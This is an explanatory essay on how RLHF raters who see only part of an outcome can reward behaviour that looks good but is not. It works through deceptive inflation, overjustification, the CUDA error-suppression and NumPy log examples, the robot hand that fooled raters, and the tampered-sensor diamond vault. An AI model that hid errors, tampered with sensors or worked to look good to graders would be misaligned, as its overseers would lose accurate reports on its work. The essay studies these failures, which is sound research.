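# Unobserved and delayed consequences when an AI's rater sees only part of the outcome

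## What can a rater miss?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise what they want but cannot write it down as a formula, such as a helpful answer, a fair summary or a clean backflip. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in building chatbots and software agents. The *rater* supplies the judgement, and may be a person, an AI model standing in for a person, or an automated test.

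The rating stands in for the goal, so what the rater sees matters a great deal. Raters often see only part of what the system did, and they often rate it before all of its effects have appeared.

### From a rating to a behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using video games and simulated robots. From time to time, a contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict those choices, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted the agent to raise the predicted score. These steps ran at the same time, so contractors kept comparing clips of new behaviour, and their choices kept updating the reward model.

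Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest, which made the method practical. OpenAI's blog post on the same project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. So the agent mostly learned from a prediction of what a person would have said after seeing only a short clip.

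Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to general-purpose language models. They hired 40 contractors to rank a model's answers, fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the language model. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside a newer method in which an automatic check supplies the score, for instance by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Such a check is also a rater, and it can miss whatever its tests do not cover.

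Four terms from reinforcement learning recur in this subject. A *policy* is the system's rule for acting: for each situation, it gives a probability to each possible action. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

Here R(s_t) is the reward for the state of the world at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In Lambert's example, a thermostat's policy turns the heater on or off according to the temperature and earns a reward of 1 for each step when the room is within two degrees of the target. With γ at 1, the return is the number of steps within that range.

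For a chatbot, an episode is usually one prompt and one answer, and the answer gets a single score. An episode's boundaries are harder to draw for an agent on a long job. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can span several transcripts.

How much can comparisons teach a learning system about what the rater values? The usual model of a rater allows for mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. It puts the probability of preferring episode A to episode B at

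$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

where β measures how sharply the rater tells better from worse. The formula also runs backwards. A rater who picks A over B 80% of the time reveals that A's return is higher by ln(4)/β, or about 1.39/β. With enough comparisons of every pair, a learner can work out every return up to one constant added to all of them, and adding a constant does not change which policy is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate this result, which they credit to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. It is a strong guarantee, but it assumes a rater who sees the entire course of events. Most of their paper concerns what happens without that assumption.

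### Hidden events, altered records and late effects

A rater has only a *partial observation* when several courses of events could have produced what the rater sees. The *true return* is the total value, by the rater's own values, of everything that happened, including what the rater didn't see. The *apparent return* is the value the rater expects, given what the rater saw and believes about the rest. Ratings reflect the apparent return, so training on them pushes up the apparent return. The two returns are equal under full observation, but under partial observation they can differ in at least three ways.

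The rater never sees some events. Lang and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT searches the web, the user reads the answer but not the pages that the model read, and still gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They describe OpenAI's privacy policy as allowing the company to train on that feedback. An answer that garbles its source may look as good as a faithful one to a user who has never opened the source.

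In other cases the rater does get a record, but the system has altered it. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs graphics drivers and CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, while a person follows along in a log. The CUDA installation fails. If the assistant has added a short instruction to the command that throws error messages away, the failure leaves no trace in the log. The software is missing either way, but the log without the error looks better, and a rater who is not suspicious enough will prefer it. This is a small case of *sensor tampering*, which means changing what the instruments or logs show without bringing about what they are meant to show. (The best-known thought experiment on the subject involves a diamond in a vault.)

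These two cases are mathematically nearly the same, since in both one observation fits several histories, but in practice they call for different responses. Showing the user the web pages would supply the missing information in the search case, though reading them would take time. Showing more of a doctored log would not help the person waiting for CUDA, who needs a source of evidence that the assistant could not edit.

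A rater can also miss effects that come after the rating. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree and rates the answer that evening. They won't know whether the advice was good until next summer. The rater misses the result because it hasn't happened yet, not because anyone hid it or tampered with anything. Mallen and Shlegeris give a higher-stakes example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A developer may want an AI to speed up research over many years, but nobody can measure that in time to train on it, so the developer rewards the AI for what looks like progress now. The rating is then a forecast, and would still be one even if the rater could observe everything that had happened so far.

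A rater misses effects that come after the rating. For a chatbot whose episode is one prompt and one answer, these include everything the user goes on to do with the answer. Delay alone does not cause the problem, because a reinforcement learner can handle late consequences as long as they arrive within the episode and somebody scores them. In the video game *Seaquest*, for example, a submarine can run out of oxygen, and the agents that OpenAI trained on human feedback learned to value oxygen.

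### The robot hand of 2017

In the standard early example, from the same project as the backflip, OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot to grasp objects, with people judging video of its attempts. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

A flat image carries little information about depth. A hand closed around an object can look nearly the same as a hand hovering in front of it, and raters who cannot tell the two apart will score them alike. The camera worked and nobody doctored the video, so the case belongs with the hidden events, although the missing depth mattered because of where the hand was. The repair fits that reading, since the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, and OpenAI reports that this fixed the problem.

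OpenAI described such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators", but nothing in the set-up required a plan to deceive. Trial and error turned up a movement that people tended to prefer, and training made it more common. The case is slight evidence, because the post gives it only a few sentences and an animation and doesn't report how often it happened. It does show that the problem can arise without an advanced system or a careless rater. Lang and colleagues later gave a formal account of the behaviours that training on partial observations favours, which they called *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*.

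### Lacking information and judging badly

A rating can also be wrong because the rater had all the evidence and misread it. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, distinguishes this failure from missing evidence in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. The accuracy of a rater's beliefs depends on both how much evidence there is and how well the rater interprets it. In his extreme case, a robot goes into a room without a camera. The person outside may reason flawlessly and have a perfectly calibrated idea of what robots tend to do in such rooms, but still can't give useful feedback on what this one did.

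Bad judgement is a problem in its own right, and developers may not know how large it is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for how far the raters agreed with one another. Random errors are fairly harmless, because they tend to average out over many comparisons and a reward model can allow for them. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make some errors however large the difference between two clips. More comparisons don't correct for a consistent bias or for missing information, since even careful raters will make the same mistake if they all look through the same badly placed camera.

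The boundary between not seeing the facts and judging them badly is not always sharp. A rater may have a complete log of several thousand lines but read only forty of them. Emmons says he studied partial observation partly because it might also represent limits on reasoning, as when a chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect "sees" facts about the game that the opponent cannot work out. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Training or replacing raters may correct bad judgement, but it doesn't help when raters are never shown the relevant facts, which is the main concern here.

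### Three aims behind the same behaviour

So far the AI's own aims have not come into it. They matter once one asks how a system that has learned from ratings will act where the ratings are unreliable or absent. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a motivation towards X as a pattern in the system that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. They mean this as a way to summarise and predict behaviour, with no claim that a neural network contains a part that corresponds to a desire. In that sense three motivations are worth telling apart:

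- An *intended-value agent* aims at the outcome its designers wanted, whether or not anyone sees it.
- An *approval agent* aims at the rater's favourable judgement.
- A *reward agent* aims at the recorded training score, however that score comes about.

These types are idealised. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite possible that a real system ends up with a mix of narrower drives that happen to score well together. Much of the literature also doesn't distinguish approval from reward. For instance, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for any tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

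Suppose a rater sees everything that matters, including late effects, judges it correctly and records the judgement faithfully. Better outcomes then earn higher approval, and higher approval earns a higher score, so the course of action that is best for one of these is best for all three. Three equally capable agents, one pursuing each of these, would therefore do the same thing and collect the same ratings. More training on those ratings would reinforce all three equally, so it could not favour one over the others. Højmark and colleagues make the practical version of this point, that an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay by Mallen and Shlegeris, adds that motivations which produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once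 the system is in use.

The argument needs every link from outcome to judgement to score to hold, and any of them can fail. Højmark and colleagues show a failure in which nothing was hidden. They asked a model late in its training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A fault in the software that stores the scores would break the link between the rater's judgement and the score the training algorithm receives. A gap in observation breaks the earlier link between the outcome and the rater's judgement. The recorded score may still match the rater's approval exactly, but both now follow the apparent return, and an agent that aims at the true return can have reason to act differently.

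## What does training reward when the rater sees only part of the outcome?

Training on ratings raises the apparent return. To work out the effect on the true return, Lang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) compared the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is actually best. If the two differ, the rater must overestimate the better-looking policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The proof takes little more than subtraction, but it relies on a mathematical model of how a rater judges what they can't see, and most doubts about the result concern that model.

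### How the model turns events into ratings

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one step, such as "driver installed, CUDA installation failed, error message thrown away". An episode is a sequence of states, written $\vec{s}$. Its true return $G(\vec{s})$ is the sum of the rewards the rater would give those states if they could see them all. The agent sees the states, but the rater sees only an observation $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. In the basic version of the model, observations are *deterministic*, meaning the same sequence always produces the same observation, though different sequences may also produce identical observations.

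The rater has to guess the rest. Their belief, $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})$, is the probability they give to the sequence $\vec{s}\,'$ after seeing the observation $\vec{o}$. The model permits any belief whose probabilities add up to 1, so the rater may be gullible, paranoid or exactly right. The apparent return of an episode is then the average value of everything the rater thinks may have happened:

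$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\; G(\vec{s}\,')$$

In his interview with Filan, Emmons gives the example of a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. Suppose the parents value a clean room at 10 and a room with dirt under the couch at −5. When they see a tidy floor, they think it 80% likely that the room is clean, so the apparent return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The parents see the same floor whether the child cleaned properly or hid the dirt, so the child gets 7 either way.

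When the rater compares two episodes, the model uses the same S-shaped curve as under full observation, but applies it to apparent returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(A) - G_{\text{obs}}(B))}}$$

A policy can lead to different episodes on different runs, so its overall scores are averages. $J(\pi)$ is the average true return of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average apparent return.

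### Why training selects the policy that looks best

The learning algorithm has the full record of each episode, and ordinary RLHF treats every comparison as a judgement of that record. But the rater saw only part of it, so the choices reflect differences in apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, rather than true return, $G$. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ for every episode, up to one added constant, and uses it as if it were $G$. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average score, which is the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

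We can also read $J_{\text{obs}}$ as the average value of the events the rater imagines. Training favours whatever leads the rater to imagine good events. Making good events happen is one way to do this, but other ways may be easier.

The derivation assumes that the reward model can give any score to any whole episode. Many reward models instead add up scores for single states, and such a sum can't always reproduce $G_{\text{obs}}$, because the meaning of a blank line in a log, for example, depends on the lines around it. Emmons thinks this restriction could sometimes help, because a learner limited to state scores might infer from several comparisons which state the rater valued, and then pursue that state without the display that went with it. Lang and colleagues argue that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward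 model, also ends up maximising the same apparent return.

### The theorem and its proof

For any single episode, the rater's estimate can be too high or too low. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which it is too high, or zero if it isn't, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it is too low, or zero:

$$E^{+}(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})) \qquad E^{-}(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

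At most one of these is above zero in any episode, so $E^{+} - E^{-}$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where the bars mark averages. A policy looks better than it is by exactly its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. For answers that are simply right (1) or wrong (0), with a rater who accepts or rejects each one outright, average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. Average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected.

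Two definitions name the ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best policy, $\pi^*$:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than that of $\pi^*$ and its apparent return is also higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than that of $\pi^*$ and its true return is also lower.

Suppose the policy that training selects, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, isn't truly best, and the truly best policy, $\pi^*$, isn't among the best-looking policies. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger than for $\pi^*$. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must have more overestimation than $\pi^*$, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it shows deceptive inflation,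 because it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it shows overjustification, because it is also worse. Theorem 4.5 of the paper states that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show at least one of the two.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on how much true return is lost when training selects a policy other than the best one. The loss can be no larger than the selected policy's evaluation error (its apparent return minus its true return) minus the best policy's. If a developer could show that every available policy's apparent return is within 1 point of its true return, the selected policy's true return would be at most 2 points below the best policy's. Showing this for every policy would be hard, because training searches for policies where the error is large.

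Overjustification is the less familiar of the two failures, and it can look like good conduct. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next step. The adviser ends up better informed, but the research suffers. Emmons told Filan that he wouldn't necessarily call overjustification a new danger. He sees it as a trade-off between getting good results and knowing about them, and as a partly hopeful sign, because the pressure that rewards hiding failures also rewards revealing successes. Filan interprets overjustification as a downside of having to guard against deception.

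### Hiding a failed installation

The example of the assistant that installs graphics drivers and CUDA illustrates the theorem with numbers. Installing the driver always succeeds and is worth 1. The assistant may then stop or try to install CUDA, which succeeds with probability $p$. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the installation fails and the assistant has suppressed error messages, the user loses a further $r$ because they have a broken installation and no sign of it.

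A successful CUDA installation shows up in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. But the log looks the same whether the assistant hid a failed CUDA installation or chose to stop after installing the driver. In both cases, it has one line confirming the driver and nothing about CUDA. A rater who sees this log assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, and this is the only part of the rater's belief that matters here.

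When p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, a hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, and stopping has a true return of 1. The rater can't tell them apart and values both at the average, −2. A visible failure has a true return of −4, and the rater values it correctly.

| After installing the driver, the assistant... | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
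| tries CUDA and logs errors openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Open logging is best, and the rater values it accurately. Suppressing errors is half a point worse but looks one point better to the rater, so training selects it. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and half of all attempts fail, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for open logging. This is deceptive inflation, and it fits the inequality from Li and colleagues because the loss of 0.5 is smaller than the extra error of 1.5.

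How suspicious would the rater have to be to prevent this? The two ways of attempting the installation differ only when it fails. A visible failure looks worth −4, and a hidden one looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding pays if

$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the rater must be more than 83% sure that a log without errors conceals a failure before training favours honesty. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success, but it falls as the rater minds concealment more. At r = 10 it is one third, because even a modest suspicion of something the rater minds that much lowers the rating.

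If r = 0, a hidden failure is no worse for the user than a visible one. Suppressing errors then ties with open logging for the highest true return, and the theorem no longer applies. The rater still overestimates the assistant, by 1.25 on average, and the behaviour still meets the definition of deceptive inflation. The theorem guarantees that a loss of true return comes with one of the two failures, but it doesn't rule out either failure occurring without a loss.

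### When suspicion makes things worse

A suspicious rater would seem to be the obvious answer. With p = 0.5 that is correct, since any suspicion above 5/6 leads training to the best policy. The picture changes when CUDA will probably fail. An attempt is worth making only if 10p exceeds 5(1 − p), which means a chance of success above one third. At p = 0.1 the assistant should install the driver and stop. Here are the values when r = 1 and the rater is highly suspicious, with p_H = 0.9:

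| After installing the driver, the assistant... | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The rater mistakes the assistant's sensible decision to stop for a concealed disaster and values it at −4.4. Training therefore selects an attempt that the rater can see, even though it fails nine times out of ten, because a visible failure shows that the assistant hid nothing. The user ends up 3.5 points worse off than if the assistant had stopped. This is overjustification, because the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to zero.

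Lowering the suspicion doesn't help. At p_H = 0.5, stopping looks worth −2, the open attempt −2.5 and the suppressed attempt −0.7, so training goes back to rewarding hidden errors. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion makes training favor stopping. A suppressed attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping and gets the same rating, while one that succeeds gets the highest rating available. A suppressed attempt therefore looks better than stopping if it has any chance of success, however bad a hidden failure would be. Training leads to deceptive inflation if the rater is trusting and to overjustification if the rater is suspicious.

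### A log that nobody wanted to read

In the companion example, the silence in the log hides a success. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a success leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, which proves the success but annoys the user. Measured from the point where Python is in place, a NumPy success adds 5, a failure costs 1, and a detailed log takes $r$ off the value of a success. On seeing a log that doesn't mention NumPy, the rater believes with probability $p_D$ that the installation quietly succeeded. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are:

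| After installing Python, the assistant... | True return | Apparent return if p_D = 0.1 | Apparent return if p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing quietly is the best behaviour, but it never looks best to the rater, whatever the rater believes, so training doesn't produce it. The same was true of the right behaviour in the doomed CUDA installation. With a sceptical rater, the assistant learns to produce detailed logs, giving up half a point of true return to prove a success that the rater would otherwise have doubted. If the rater is optimistic, it learns to do nothing and take the credit. The switch between these two behaviours comes at p_D = 0.3.

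Lang and colleagues classify the idle assistant's behaviour as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because the rater credits the assistant with 4.5 points of work that it didn't do. The overjustification label is odd, because the assistant tells the rater nothing. It applies only because the quiet installation had a small underestimation error, 0.25, and an assistant that never installs anything has no quiet successes for the rater to undervalue. The formal definition tracks average errors, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with an agent showing its work.

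Small simulations of both examples agree with the algebra. A simulated rater supplied exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of episodes, an ordinary reward model learned from them, and a planning algorithm found the best policy for the learned rewards. All ten training runs in each setting produced the policy that looks best in the tables above. Lang and colleagues then varied the penalties and the rater's beliefs. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them openly exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example all but four settings matched the prediction. The reward models scored only single states, but that restriction made little difference here. Because the simulated rater was built to follow the mathematical model, the agreement is not evidence about how people rate.

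### Looking worse than you are, and still being the wrong choice

Training can go wrong even when raters don't overestimate the trained system, so measuring overestimation isn't a sufficient test, despite the theorem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has four actions that fall into two look-alike pairs. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth −20, and the rater can't tell them apart. C is worth 4 and D is worth 2, and the rater can't tell those apart either. If the rater splits their belief evenly within each pair, A looks worth −5 and C looks worth 3. Attempts at D occasionally end in B, which makes D look slightly worse than C, so training settles on C even though A is worth more.

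The trained agent chooses C, which is worth more than it looks. Comparing the agent's ratings with its real results would show that the results are slightly better than the ratings, but it would not reveal the 6 points lost by never choosing A. The agent avoids A because it resembles something terrible. In other versions of the example, the selected action looks better than it is but is still the best available.

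An agent may also conceal things it isn't responsible for. In another construction, some episodes begin in a bad state by chance, and the selected policy gives up reward to hide the bad start. With other values, it gives up reward to reveal a good start. The rater wants to judge the agent's choices, but the rating covers everything that happened, including luck.

### What if the rater knew the policy?

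In all these examples, the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. A rater with a suspicion of 0.5 keeps it whether the assistant always hides failures or never does. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears, with $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ for every policy, if the rater instead knows exactly which policy produced each episode, knows how the world works, and updates perfectly on what they see.

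In the first CUDA example, a rater who knows that the assistant always attempts the installation and always suppresses errors will recognise that a log with only the driver line hides a failure, and value it at −5. The policy's apparent return is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals its true return. If the rater knows that the assistant always stops after the driver, they value the same log at 1, which is also correct. In general, a rater with correct beliefs about the policy may misjudge a single episode, but their errors cancel when averaged over all the episodes the policy produces. Such a rater could work out the policy's average return from their knowledge of the policy, without seeing any of the episodes.

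No real rater knows exactly what the system will do in every situation, and developers who did would hardly need ratings. But the result shows that partial observation causes harm because the rater's beliefs about the system's behaviour don't keep up as that behaviour changes.

The rater's belief might catch up with the assistant's behaviour during training. In the interview with Filan, Emmons agreed that the rater and the policy are in something like a game, which his team hadn't yet analysed. The thresholds above give an idea of how the game might go. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, a rater who starts at a suspicion of 0.5 gets an assistant that hides failures. Every log with only the driver line now conceals a failure, so an accurate suspicion would be 1. If the rater raises their suspicion that far, further training leads to open logging. An assistant that logs openly never produces the ambiguous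 log, so the rater can no longer check their suspicion, and if that suspicion drifts below 5/6, training rewards hiding again.

Emmons also pointed out that a rater might choose how to form beliefs for their effect on the agent rather than for accuracy. In this example, treating every silent log as a hidden failure works well. With p = 0.1 it fails, because no fixed belief leads the assistant to stop. The ideal rater does better only by giving the same log different ratings depending on which policy produced it.

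*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Simple priming was enough to shift those beliefs. The paper gives the example of two clips of a self-driving car, one taking a short road along a cliff and the other a longer road inland. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but if training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

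That study concerns what an agent would do next, while B concerns what it has already done out of sight, so the study doesn't directly test Lang and colleagues' model. It does make a constant p_H look unrealistic. A company's instructions to its raters may well change how suspicious they are, and in the CUDA example a shift across 5/6 changes what the assistant learns to do. In their simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent acts optimally. The best results typically came when raters' beliefs about the agent were close to what training could achieve.

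### Other assumptions

People watching a software agent don't estimate a probability for every possible sequence of events, and Lang himself came to regard the model's assumption that they do as unrealistic. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that raters think in *features*, higher-level properties such as "the package works" or "the proof is correct". In their version, the rater estimates how strongly each feature is present, multiplies each estimate by how much they care about that feature, and adds up the results.

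The theorem still holds after this change. The proof uses a number for how good each episode looks and a number for how good it is, but it doesn't depend on how the rater arrived at the first number, so it also covers raters who see everything and misjudge it. In the feature version, a rater may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct, so a policy can gain reward from bad judgement as well as from missing evidence.

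The S-shaped curve is also an idealisation. It implies that the exact rate at which people make mistakes reveals how much they care. Emmons and Filan both call this assumption generous, because it gives the learning algorithm more information than real choices would. The theorem shows that training can go wrong even with this extra information.

Sometimes no rule for choosing between observations would let a rater steer training to the right policy. Lang and colleagues show this with a small counterexample involving three actions. The best action usually produces a result that looks just like the result of an inferior action, but occasionally it produces the visibly different result of the third action. If the rater prefers the shared appearance, training picks the inferior action, which produces that appearance every time. If the rater prefers the other appearance, training picks the third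 action. No consistent preference between the two appearances leads training to pick the best action.

If observations are random rather than deterministic, training no longer maximises exactly $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose a camera shows an episode from a random angle, so that it looks worth 10 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 4.5. With β at 1, the rater prefers it to an episode worth 0 almost always when it looks worth 10 and about 27% of the time when it looks worth −1, which averages to roughly 63%. A learner that inverts the logistic choice curve at 63% infers a return of about 0.55, far below 4.5, because the curve flattens at both ends and so averaging the choices isn't the same as averaging the values. The equation linking apparent return, true return and the two errors still holds, but the claim about which policy training selects needs a new argument.

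The most important restriction for chatbots may be that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI does or says. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but their analysis leaves such assurances out. This is a large omission, because language models report on their own work all the time. Li and colleagues' version of the inequality allows the observation to depend on the agent's actions as well, so the basic arithmetic still holds. But the rater's belief is harder to work out. A rater reading a log only has to ask what could have produced it, while a rater reading an AI's account of its own work also has to decide how far to trust the account.

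The learning algorithm in this section treats each rating as if the rater had seen the whole outcome. An algorithm with accurate information about what the rater saw and believed could correct some of the resulting errors, but not all.

### Best policies, and no claim about intent

The theorem applies at the end point of training, when the system has found the policy with the highest apparent return. Real training stops well short of that. A half-trained assistant may be worse than the best policy and also look worse, in which case we can't conclude anything about either kind of error. But the proof's central subtraction works for any two policies. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the other, however far from optimal both are. The theorem needs optimality only to guarantee that the trained policy looks at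 least as good as the policy it is compared with.

Emmons told Filan that his team had tried baselines other than the truly best policy in thought experiments. If you ask a robot for the name on page 79 of a phone book, a robot that stands still leaves you knowing less than one that reads the phone book aloud, but it would be strange to call the still robot deceptive. The team therefore counts only errors about things the rater values, and measures them against a policy that does the task. They considered letting users of the definition choose their own baseline, but found that the choice could change the definition's meaning too much. Filan noted that under the team's definition, an AI that misleads the rater somewhat, but less than the best policy would, doesn't count as deceptive.

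Lang and colleagues adapt Park and colleagues' definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They treat a higher overestimation error as the false belief and a higher apparent return as what the policy pursues. A system can meet both conditions without having a plan, or even a representation of the rater. Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately kept the agent's inner workings out of the definition. If an assistant tries different commands at random and the ones that discard error messages get better ratings, training will make those commands more common, and the result is deceptive inflation.

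Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive can depend on how bad the rater is at forming true beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a rater who, for some reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He said the definition of deception fits best when it describes the outcome of an optimisation process, although applying it to this robot sounds unfair. Training will tend to favour opening refrigerators if the rater's strange belief leads to more thumbs up, but not if the belief has no effect on ratings.

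For the same reason, the result probably applies beyond RLHF. Emmons thought, subject to checking the mathematics, that the trade-off depends only on the gap between how good things look and how good they are. Filan added that people who pick whatever looks best to them could produce the trade-off even if no AI were trying to. Suppose a company built fifty assistants by fifty different methods and kept the one its raters liked most. If another of the fifty was better but the raters liked it less, the assistant the company kept would show deceptive inflation or overjustification compared with the better one.

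## What do thought experiments about tampered sensors show?

A rater who can't see what happened might ask the system. In the CUDA example, the assistant sees the failed installation even though the log doesn't show it, so the rater could correct the rating if the assistant truthfully answered one question. This depends on whether training can produce a system that answers truthfully.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Latent* knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't put in its output. Their main example is a thought experiment about a diamond.

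### The diamond in the vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and motors that can stop even a sophisticated robbery when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it.

The AI's central part is a *predictor*. From the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch such videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

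A person can follow some of these plans, such as shutting a door on a thief. Other plans are too complicated to follow, so the person can judge them only by the video. Some of these keep the thief out, while others swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. All of them end in a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so they get the same apparent return, even though the true return is lower when the real diamond is gone. The search will settle on a fake diamond or a screen wherever that produces the video more reliably than keeping the thief out.

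The predictor, however, has to account for the trick. If a screen is going to cover the lens, the later part of the video depends on the screen, not the room, so the predictor must somehow represent that the screen goes up in order to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues rely on cases that they think leave little room for dispute, without formally defining what it means for a model to know something. In these cases, the predictor correctly forecasts the consequences of a swap and can forecast how people use words like "diamond" and "room", but the system still answers that the diamond is there.

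An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let the owner reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because sensors that work against today's systems may fail against more capable ones. An owner who keeps adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an arms race with it. Sending a person to look only adds another sensor, because a capable enough system could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

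### Two reporters that fit the same answers

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that people can always tell what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

At least two kinds of reporter would answer every easy case correctly. A *direct translator* turns the predictor's own representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator answers yes if there is a diamond at any point inside the vault. An *evaluation simulator* (Christiano and colleagues call it a "human simulator") uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

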